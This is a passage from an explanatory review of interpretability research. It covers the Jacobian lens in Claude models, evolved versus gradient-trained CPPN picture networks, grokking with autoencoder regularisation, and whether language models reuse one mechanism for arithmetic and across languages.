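Multiplying the residual stream at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into scores for tokens, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Each token has its own direction at each layer. The researchers call the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

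When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the spider and ant directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* demonstrates the tool on the same question with Qwen, an open model.

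Swapping the animals worked earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the animal swap had worked only because the spider direction already contained some of the direction for 8, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. In another test, the researchers represented each hidden step without using the lens and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When the researchers also prevented the J-space from changing, swapping the outside part changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials.

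These controls make the study much more convincing than the word lists alone would. They also show a weakness in similarity scores. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, but in this study a small share of the variance had most of the effect on reasoning.

Many parts of the model appear to use the same J-space directions. The same procedure for swapping France for China could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

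Other tasks bypassed the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. So the model uses information about the language in at least two ways, only one of which depends on this direction. That could be wasteful duplication or a sensible division of labour. The lens can't show which, because it doesn't trace the neurons and attention heads responsible for each use.

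The lens has other limits. It assigns directions only to single tokens, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and because it averages over prompts, it is bound to misdescribe some of them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens an imperfect approximation to a space that the model doesn't always use. The reviewer still thinks the lens could become a standard tool for auditing models, comparable to sparse autoencoders but easier to make. The reviewer takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

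### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for much longer about whether to study single neurons or whole populations. For decades they recorded one neuron at a time and plotted its firing rate against a stimulus or movement. They can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and in brain areas involved in memory and decisions, many neurons respond to mixtures of things. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews the alternative approach that grew out of this work, which treats the activity of a whole population as a point that moves through an abstract space as an animal performs a task.

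Some findings are hard to see without measuring many neurons together. While an animal remembers the frequency of a vibration, individual neurons may change what they respond to, yet the population as a whole preserves the frequency. In areas that control movement, preparation and execution can occupy different sets of dimensions, so an animal can plan a movement without making it. Bayones and colleagues stress that the same neurons can take part in both, so this separation doesn't require different types of neuron. They treat studying single neurons and studying populations as complementary.

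Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue more directly for studying single neurons. A population's geometry stays the same when its activity is rotated, so geometry alone can't explain why individual neurons respond as they do. But biological neurons can't have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy. These two constraints can favour a particular set of axes.

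In the dog and snow example, suppose the strengths $a$ and $b$ each vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1. With one neuron for each, the average total of the squared activations is 0.67. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one neuron's activation is $0.71(a-b)$, which can fall to −0.71, so it needs an added constant of 0.71 to avoid going below zero. The average total is then 1.17, which is 75 per cent higher, although both codes carry the same information. This advantage of separate neurons depends on the data, and Whittington and Dorrell say that neurons specialise only if the variables range widely enough over their possible combinations. The argument also assumes that there are enough neurons for each variable to have its own, whereas superposition begins when there are too few.

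If such constraints shape neurons, neurons can be evidence of the method a network uses. Whittington and Dorrell describe a task with four points, where the label depends on whether two coordinates match, but a third coordinate also separates the labels. When the separation is large, the network learns to use the third coordinate, with two neurons. When it is small, the network assigns one neuron to each point. The difference is obvious from the neurons, but RSA should reveal it too, because points with the same label would have identical activation vectors in the first solution and unrelated ones in the second.

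Whittington and Dorrell's example from the brain is harder to reconcile with the population view. As a rat explores a room, place cells each fire in a particular spot, while grid cells each fire at points in a regular hexagonal pattern. The two populations look much the same after a standard reduction to a few dimensions. Studying single cells led researchers to propose different roles for them, in memory and in learning reusable spatial patterns. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, since other population analyses would distinguish the two, and claim only that single neurons provide useful extra evidence.

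Their argument also applies to artificial layers with ReLU, but not to the residual stream, where coordinates can be negative. The directions found with the Jacobian lens are in the residual stream.

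## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

To find out whether a network has one copy of a mechanism or two, researchers have to examine the mechanism itself, and it helps to have a second network that does the same job differently. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull, both small enough to inspect every neuron on every input. One came from a website where people bred pictures, and the other from ordinary training.

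### Networks that turn positions into colours

The two are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes the position of one pixel and gives that pixel's colour:

$$(x,\;y,\;d,\;1)\;\longmapsto\;(h,\;s,\;v).$$

The coordinates $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1, $d$ is 1.4 times the distance from the centre, and the last input is always 1. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces a picture.

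A CPPN can draw only one picture, which shows how the network responds to every input. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the picture to all the answers a language model could give to all possible prompts, rather than to a single answer.

The same procedure works for any neuron inside the network. Colouring each pixel by the neuron's activation there, with blue for high values and red for low, gives a complete map of the neuron's responses. The map would show any second trigger that the top-activating examples miss. Kumar and colleagues still inspect neurons, but they inspect all of them, over every input.

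The neurons in these CPPNs use several functions. One is the Gaussian $2e^{-x^2}-1$, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A neuron that applies it to the horizontal coordinate produces a pattern that is symmetric from left to right, and so does any later neuron that depends only on this one and on height. A sine function produces repeating stripes.

Symmetry makes fracture easy to see. Imagine two networks that each draw a pair of eyes. Let $b(u)$ be a bump that has the same value at $u$ and $-u$ and is zero when $u$ is more than 0.4 from zero. The networks could compute

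$$b(|x|-0.5)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b(x-0.5)+b(x+0.5).$$

The two formulas give identical pictures. But the first has one number for the position of both eyes, so changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 moves both eyes outwards. The second has a separate number for each eye, so changing one number moves only one eye. Kumar and colleagues would call the second network fractured, because it stores the same fact twice. You can't see this in the picture, but you can find it by changing a single number.

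### Breeding a skull

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008 and closed around 2016. It showed each user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. The program then produced the next 15 by making small random changes to the parents' networks, combining them if there were several. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

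The program used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with a very small network and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. It also chooses the function that each new neuron applies. Nobody gave Picbreeder's users a target, and they often changed direction when something interesting turned up, such as when a picture of an egg mutated into a teapot.

Among the skull's ancestors, left–right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull. A rough face with eyes and a mouth came in between. Kumar and colleagues think this order is important because, once the network mirrored one side of the picture onto the other, later mutations could improve both sides at once.

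### Training a second network to copy it

The evolved skull network had irregular connections, many of which skipped several layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it to a standard dense network, in which each neuron can receive input from every neuron in the layer before. They sorted the neurons into layers and, wherever a connection skipped a layer, added neurons that pass a value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the original.

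After this conversion, the evolved solution is one possible setting of the dense architecture's weights. The researchers then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. Training ran for 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.003, and every step used all 65,536 pixels to reduce the mean squared error in colour. The finished picture looks the same as the original.

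Without the conversion, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the original evolved wiring from random weights and never produced a proper skull.

### What the neurons and weights revealed

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different neurons correspond to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network contains 24 distinct patterns, not counting repeats from neurons that only pass values along.

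The trained network's maps are a patchwork of fine, irregular shapes, many of which look little like a skull. None of its 12 hidden layers seems to represent the two sides as mirror images, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

The trained network also has many more distinct patterns, but their number is weaker evidence than what they look like. The evolved network grew from a few neurons, whereas the trained one began with all its neurons connected at random, so nearly every neuron in it had its own pattern before training started.

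To see what each weight does, the researchers used weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight, kept the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves a recognisable face. In the trained network, sweeps distort the picture and usually break its symmetry in ways that mean nothing to a viewer. Kumar and colleagues chose the displayed sweeps to show each network at its best while still representing most of its weights, and they also published the complete set.

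Sweeps favour the evolved network in one way, because Picbreeder selected for networks that respond well to small weight changes. Mutations are such changes, and users were unlikely to keep breeding a picture whose offspring were incoherent. Ordinary training does not select for this. According to earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, Picbreeder's networks did become more resistant to harmful mutations. This makes the result less surprising, but the result still matters because they worry that a fractured network will be hard to modify or build on.

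### A butterfly, an apple and a more ordinary network

Two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results. The evolved butterfly network acquires symmetry early, and sweeping its weights changes both wings together. The trained copy encodes the left and right wings separately, and sweeping its weights often damages one wing without a matching change in the other.

The apple tests a different part of the idea, the separation of things that ought to be independent. Its evolved network handles the background, the body of the apple and the stem separately before combining them, and one weight does nothing but swing the stem around. In the trained copy, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and another changes the colours of the stem and background together. These are small examples of entanglement. (The apple needed a learning rate ten times lower than the other two pictures.)

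The researchers also trained standard networks that used only ReLU, because the other trained networks had inherited an odd mixture of sines, Gaussians and other functions that might have suited evolution better than gradient descent. The ReLU networks reproduced all three pictures and still looked disorganised. In the ReLU network for the skull, many maps contain a skull shape covered in erratic fine detail, which later layers cancel out.

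### Looking along other axes

Disorder in the neuron maps could also come from the choice of axes, as it did in the dog and snow example. Suppose two neurons could hold the patterns $x^2$, which is symmetric, and $x$, which isn't. After a rotation of 45 degrees, they hold

$$0.71\,(x^2-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.71\,(x^2+x).$$

Both maps are now lopsided, even though the layer still contains a perfectly symmetric pattern that the next layer can recover by adding them.

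Kumar and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden order by mapping each layer's principal components instead of its neurons. The trained skull network looked slightly better organised along these directions, but still far less orderly than the evolved one.

This test can detect symmetry even when a rotation hides it. Across a picture centred on zero, $x^2$ and $x$ are uncorrelated, so principal components would separate them and undo the rotation exactly. The same is true of any rotated set of patterns that a left–right flip either leaves unchanged or reverses in sign, provided no two components have the same variance. If the trained skull were only a rotated version of such a set, the analysis should have revealed the symmetry. But principal components can miss patterns that the network has stretched as well as rotated, and they can't separate more patterns than there are neurons.

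For a second test, the researchers picked a random column of weights in a random layer and moved it in a random direction. This is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull again changed in meaningful and symmetric ways, while the trained one became distorted. The test compares typical directions, so it could miss a few good ones in the trained network, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try every possible rotation. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the choice of axes explains the whole difference.

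### How fair was the comparison?

The evolved networks went through two rounds of human selection. Picbreeder's users selected pictures they liked, and people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues then picked three pictures out of thousands. They cite a systematic study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2018) that found well-separated controls in many Picbreeder networks, so the three are probably not flukes.

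The first worry is harder to dismiss, because human choice may be part of the explanation. Users saw only pictures, so they couldn't choose a network for its tidy maps, but by choosing among mutated offspring they indirectly rewarded networks that vary in sensible ways. An experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) suggests that the evolutionary algorithm isn't the whole explanation. They ran NEAT with existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no users to guide it, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues see this as a hint that aiming at a fixed target causes fracture, whether the method is evolution or gradient descent. It is only a hint, because a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

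Earle and colleagues replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each run the models completed 2,000 breeding sessions. They found some recognisable pictures, including a car, but their collections were usually less varied than the human one, with many near-copies of the same few forms. The researchers compared pictures and family trees but not neuron maps, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models' choices also lead to well-organised networks. Examining the networks behind these pictures would help separate the effect of human taste from the effect of searching without a target.

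The two processes also had to meet different requirements. Gradient descent trained its network on every pixel of the skull, so there were no unseen pixels on which a symmetric solution could do better than a patchwork. The evolved network had to keep producing good pictures as its weights changed. The experiment shows convincingly that identical behaviour can come from very different representations. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent would also produce a patchwork when a unified representation would work better.

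Kumar and colleagues judged the maps by eye and gave no score for fracture. The two skull networks differ so clearly that a score is hardly needed, but intermediate cases are difficult to rank without one. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly comparison in *Are UFOs Real?* and again found mostly irregular maps in the ordinary network. They also showed several neurons from that network that do capture the butterfly's symmetry. A researcher who published only those neurons would make the network look well organised.

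### The effect of wiring and depth

Perhaps gradient descent can find an orderly solution if the architecture allows fewer alternatives. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* by keeping the evolved skull network's sparse wiring and retraining its remaining weights from random values. With suitable settings, many of the resulting maps were symmetric, though the network was less orderly than the original. They describe the effect as fragile, which fits Kumar and colleagues' three failures on the unconverted wiring.

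Do and colleagues also developed a way to prune a dense network, since there is normally no evolved network to copy the wiring from. For each neuron, they find the neuron in the same layer with the most similar map. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they remove one of the pair at random. They then train the network further and repeat. For the skull picture, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining maps were much more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods did not produce similar order at comparable sizes, so removing weights isn't enough by itself.

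The dense network may already have contained orderly patterns beneath a lot of redundancy, or the order may have formed only during the retraining that follows each round of pruning. The removed neurons are not necessarily near-copies, because the threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons. With 20 active neurons, that is only 0.05, on a scale where identical maps score 1.

Depth had an equally strong effect. The pruned skull was orderly with 12 layers, but not with 11 or 13. The butterfly and apple each had their own best depth too. Do and colleagues found that pictures which compress less well as PNG files tend to need more layers, and they use this to predict a good depth for new pictures. The prediction has a margin of six layers either way, so it can only narrow the search when a single layer can determine whether the result is orderly.

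Do and colleagues propose a score to replace judgement by eye. They change each nonzero weight by a fixed amount, show the original and altered pictures to a vision-language model, and calculate the share of weights that pass. But they define a pass in two conflicting ways. In the main text, a weight passes if the altered picture still shows the same object. In the appendix, they ask the model whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so "yes" means nearly the opposite. A useless weight that changes nothing would pass under the first definition, and a weight that destroys the skull might pass under the second. The order they found is therefore still best judged by looking at the maps.

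Do and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A larger network can produce the same picture with many redundant arrangements, so orderly arrangements should make up a smaller share of all its solutions. If a picture requires $P$ basic parts and the network has $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, their proof limits this share to

$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{PL}}.$$

For three parts, they predict that the best size is two layers of six neurons. The formula then gives 120/46,656, or about 0.26 per cent, and the share shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. Yet they explain why training succeeds at the best size by arguing that nearly all solutions there are orderly, which contradicts their own limit. The trend may well be real, since networks of the predicted width did most often learn orderly solutions in a small experiment with striped patterns, but this argument doesn't explain it.

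### Rewarding regular patterns during training

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original comparison, keep gradient descent but change its objective. Alongside the main network, they train a second one called a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder that compresses the main network's activation patterns and then restores them. Its bottleneck holds only two or four numbers, unlike the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Regular patterns should be easier to restore after this compression than irregular ones.

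The main network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{UFO}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary error, $L_{\text{UFO}}$ is the autoencoder's mean squared error in restoring the patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The researchers rescale every neuron's activations to the same mean and variance first, because otherwise the main network could reduce $L_{\text{UFO}}$ by making its activations tiny. They start with $\lambda$ at zero so that the network can begin to learn the task before this pressure sets in.

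If the autoencoder learned to restore every pattern equally well, it would gradually adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it using only the activations it already restores best, often as few as a tenth of the total. The main network is still penalized for the rest.

They tried two versions on the butterfly. The first compresses the complete map of each neuron, and the second compresses the activations of a whole layer at one pixel. In successful runs, both produced noticeably more regular and symmetric maps than ordinary training. This weakens the suspicion that gradient descent can't find such representations at all. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and some networks failed to draw the butterfly properly. Even the successful ones lost some detail in the butterfly's small body.

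The first version also produced many neurons with nearly the same regular map, which is awkward for a method meant to produce unified representations. The penalty can encourage regularity without discouraging copies, because repeating a compressible pattern adds little to the penalty.

### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues looked at whether neat maps help a network to learn in cases of grokking, where a network fits its training data early but succeeds on unseen data only much later.

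Their task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to zero after 96. For example, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 times 34 is 102, which is 5 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of them and tested it on the other half every 1,000 steps. They counted it as having grokked when it got at least 99 per cent of the unseen problems right. In one typical run without a UFO, the transformer fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to grok.

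The usual way to speed up grokking is weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With weight decay alone, grokking took a median of 98,000 steps across eight random seeds. The table gives the medians for runs with a UFO added and for two controls. In one control, the researchers updated the autoencoder on all patterns. In the other, the autoencoder kept its initial random weights.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Updated on the best-restored patterns | Updated on all patterns | Never updated |
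|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs grokked |
| A layer's neurons, on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights, on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best result was 8,000 steps, about 12 times faster than with weight decay alone. All eight runs grokked in every other setting except the first, where one run of the selectively updated version did not grok within the 150,000-step limit.

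The most informative control is the random autoencoder, which never learned anything. When it compressed whole layers, it cut the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000 or 33,000, and did better than the autoencoder that learned from all patterns. So part of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck, which requires no learned model of a good representation. Selective learning improved on this in every case, most clearly for attention. On individual attention weights, the random autoencoder was harmful, and seven of the eight runs failed to grok in time.

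Without weight decay or a UFO, the median time to grok was 1,255,000 steps. A UFO for individual attention weights reduced it to 11,000, about 114 times faster, although two of the eight runs never grokked within four million steps. All runs grokked with the versions that compressed whole layers, with medians of 16,000 steps for attention and 66,000 for neurons. The version for individual neurons, which most closely resembles the maps that inspired the method, succeeded in only one of eight runs.

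These effects are large, but the figures count only the main network's training steps and leave out the computation needed to run and train the autoencoder, so they don't directly show how much computation is saved. Sheppard and colleagues also found the UFO settings by trial and error and reused them for the controls, which might have done better with settings tuned for them. They tested only one strength of weight decay, chosen because it made the transformer grok reliably after about 100,000 steps. A different strength could make the advantage larger or smaller.

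The experiment also complicates the case against ordinary training. With weight decay alone, all eight transformers eventually solved the unseen problems. The researchers tracked one of them over time and plotted its neurons' responses on a 97-by-97 grid of possible problems, where highly regular patterns gradually developed. Gradient descent therefore found an orderly representation without evolution, although it took a very long time. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that grokking might sometimes repair a fractured representation, but they doubted that it does so reliably, because it depends on details such as weight decay and the amount of data.

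### From one picture to a large model

A language model is trained on the same idea in many contexts, which could push it to learn one general mechanism. A skull network learns only one picture, so it never had that pressure. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) argues that fragmented understanding is the default, because a network can fit its data in many ways and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the network's predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify the pieces, though unification can happen under the right conditions. The skull and modular division experiments fit this view well. The skull network could fit every pixel with a patchwork, while the modular division network couldn't solve unseen problems until it had learned something more general.

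Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as proof that a network can perform excellently and still be fractured. They don't claim to have shown that large models are fractured, but they look for signs of it in language models' mistakes and circuits. They also worry that more data will help least at the edge of human knowledge, where data is scarcest. On their account, a model could represent ordinary arithmetic in a unified way but a new branch of mathematics only as a patchwork.

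They suggest bringing the toy closer to a language model by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually represents symmetry once for all of them. Do and colleagues took a small step in this direction by training a single network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. Even after pruning, its maps showed none of the order that the same method had produced for each picture separately. But these three pictures have much less in common than a set of skulls would, so sharing parts between them would have helped the network less.

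## Whether large language models reuse one mechanism or keep many

Addition comes up in sums, invoices, timetables and physics problems. Kumar and colleagues worry that a language model learns a separate way of adding for each, much as the trained skull network drew the two sides of the face separately. Well-designed software also has many parts, so finding many parts inside a model isn't enough to show that it is fractured. Parts indicate fracture if they do the same job in different contexts, and a sensible division of labour if each contributes something the others lack. The judgement also depends on whether the same architecture could hold a better arrangement, as it could for the skull.

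### One rule for each part of the board

One of Kumar and colleagues' main examples is the kind of network trained on Othello games, in which probes can detect whose stone is on each square. The network has eight layers and 25 million parameters, and it predicts legal moves from a list of the moves so far. In 2024, researchers traced the connections of individual neurons to find out how the network computes the state of the board. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A second neuron suppresses the first if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

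The researchers also found 610 neurons that each detect the arrangements of stones that make one particular move legal, with an F1 above 0.99. When they switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probabilities of other moves hardly changed.

By Kumar and colleagues' definition this is fracture, because Othello has a single rule for turning stones over and the network has many local versions of it. But the architecture may make these local versions hard to avoid. A person updates the board after every move, which can take 60 consecutive steps. The network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into the early ones. Its design also applies the same weights to every move in the list, but not to every square. The researchers didn't show that a tidier solution would fit into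 this network, and they couldn't rule out that it has a compact algorithm alongside the local rules. The example therefore shows duplication but is weak evidence that training missed a better solution.

### Subtraction by many partial clues

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in ordinary language models. They studied how Llama 3 8B completes problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's activations in turn with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted towards that problem's answer. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to solve the problems.

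The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple rule. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

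Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. In the second, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off for each problem using only the neurons' rules. Switching off neurons whose rules fitted the problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules didn't.

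Researchers have described arithmetic in Llama 3 both as a bag of tricks and as a modular design, so it is unclear whether it counts as fracture. Suppose one neuron supports results between 150 and 180, and another supports results that end in 8. The first leaves 31 candidates, and together they leave 158, 168 and 178. The neurons don't duplicate each other, and a few more clues of this kind would single out 158. Arora and colleagues found such clues in Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron tracks the last digit of a sum and another tracks the tens digit. In *ADAG*, they grouped neurons automatically and found one group for sums near 40 or 140 and another for even sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that largely separate sets of neurons in Llama 3 and Olmo 2 produce the different digits of an answer, and interprets this as a sign of modularity.

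Neurons that respond to ranges of results are harder to defend. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 and one for results from 400 to 450 seem to do the same job in different places, like the Othello neurons. But overlapping ranges may be pieces of one smooth curve, which would be a sign of good organisation. We can't tell which is true by looking at the neurons one at a time.

The model's errors are better evidence of a flaw. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. Contrary to what they expected, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A proper algorithm wouldn't fail because of such a small difference in support. Training didn't remove the problem in Pythia 6.9B either. Its rules built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign of a late change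 to a more general method like the one Sheppard and colleagues saw when their transformer grokked modular division.

The way these models receive numbers may have put them at a disadvantage, though. Llama 3 8B receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't line up the digits as a person would. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

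### Two paths to 95

The best-known example is how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and traced which features led to each answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, using features such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", and arrives at about 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

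Kumar and colleagues cite this as another case of heuristics in place of a unified algorithm. But it looks like a division of labour, in which one path estimates the sum and the other finds its last digit. The combination is sound because, if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number within that distance has the right last digit. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, since 85 is 7 away. The method taught in schools has to add the last digits first to find out whether to carry a 1, whereas these two paths can run at the same time, which suits a model with a limited number of layers.

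The rough path's features for particular ranges raise the same doubt as Llama's neurons. In Claude's case, the transcoder may also be responsible for the separate features, since sparse dictionaries can split a smooth quantity into pieces.

A more direct test of fracture is whether Claude uses the same parts when addition comes up elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. It was also active in a financial table where costs rose by a fixed amount from row to row, and in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year can be calculated by adding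 the volume number to 1959.

The researchers then replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9 while the model was completing the citation. Its prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model gets the last digit of the year by addition. This is close to the test needed for the brick and apple counters, and Claude passed it. If the model had a separate adder for citations, changing a feature from its ordinary arithmetic should have made no difference.

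This result shows that some very different contexts share an adder, but not that all do, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found duplication in the same model, which gets from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut that skips that step. A single network can evidently reuse some mechanisms and duplicate others, sometimes within one answer.

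### The same idea in different languages

Different languages express the same ideas with different tokens, so they can be used to test whether a model reuses one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked in every language. But the synonym features had to be about six times stronger than normal, and only 10 of the 27 features were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages, so the sharing is incomplete.

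To see how common shared features are across languages, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. This is some of the best evidence for representational optimism, because a concept that the smaller model represented separately in English and Chinese may share one representation in the larger model.

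It is less certain that models share mechanisms between prose and code. When Yuan and Su copied the whole activation vector from an English version of a problem into a mathematical version, their five models kept 65 to 73 per cent of their ten most likely next tokens. For English into Python code, they kept only 16 to 22 per cent. Yuan and Su suggest that models separate descriptions from procedures more sharply than ordinary language from formal notation. But the figure for English into Chinese was 27 to 50 per cent, lower than for English into mathematics, which would be odd if the score mainly measured shared reasoning. The copied vector also carries information about which token should come next, so a low score may only mean that the two versions continue with different tokens.

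### Copies that training fails to merge

None of these studies shows whether a model that keeps separate copies of a mechanism could have done better. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, designed an experiment where a better solution was certain to exist. They gave a model several copies of its vocabulary, so that "apple" had one token number in the first copy and an unrelated number in the second. Each passage of English used one copy throughout. In effect, the model had to learn several languages with the same grammar and meanings but no words in common. The better solution was to learn English once and work out which tokens correspond.

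Models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, were trained on 131 billion tokens of web text. The models didn't merge the copies. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight vocabularies as with one. If it had shared nothing between vocabularies and had unlimited room, the factor would have been about eight, since each vocabulary appeared in only an eighth of the text. The final loss was also higher with more vocabularies at every model size, which suggests that the copies were competing for space.

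Two further experiments showed that a unified solution was possible. In one, the researchers gave matching tokens the same starting vectors but let them change separately during training, and the penalty disappeared. In the other, they took a model trained with one vocabulary and duplicated its token vectors. After a short adjustment period, it handled several vocabularies as well as it had handled one. As in the skull experiment, the architecture could hold the better arrangement, but ordinary training from random weights didn't find it.

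Howe and Wingate tested whether it helps to show the model which tokens correspond, by adding passages that appeared twice, once in each of two vocabularies. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, yet in most settings they still learned each vocabulary separately. In a billion-parameter model with eight vocabularies, translation pairs made no real difference at a quarter of the data but clearly lowered the loss at half. With two vocabularies, they raised the loss slightly. An extra training objective that pulled matching passages together removed over 80 per cent of the penalty for six or eight vocabularies, about a quarter of it for four, and none for two. The researchers don't know why more copies are easier to merge. Perhaps training puts little pressure on the model to merge them while it still has room for duplicates.

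In a more natural test, they trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as short biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts when asked to continue a biography. Adding the questions and answers to the training data reduced this to 18.8 per cent, even though they contained the same facts. When the two formats had separate vocabularies, recall was 51.5 per cent. So the formats interfered with each other more when they shared tokens, which resembles what Kumar and colleagues call entanglement.

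Howe and Wingate removed the hints found in real languages, such as shared names, numerals and loan words, and chose the number of people to strain the model's capacity. They ran most experiments only once. They accept that the problem could disappear in larger models, and the greater overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that some of it does. They showed that a language model can translate perfectly between two forms of the same knowledge without sharing what it learns from one with the other.

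### What behaviour can reveal

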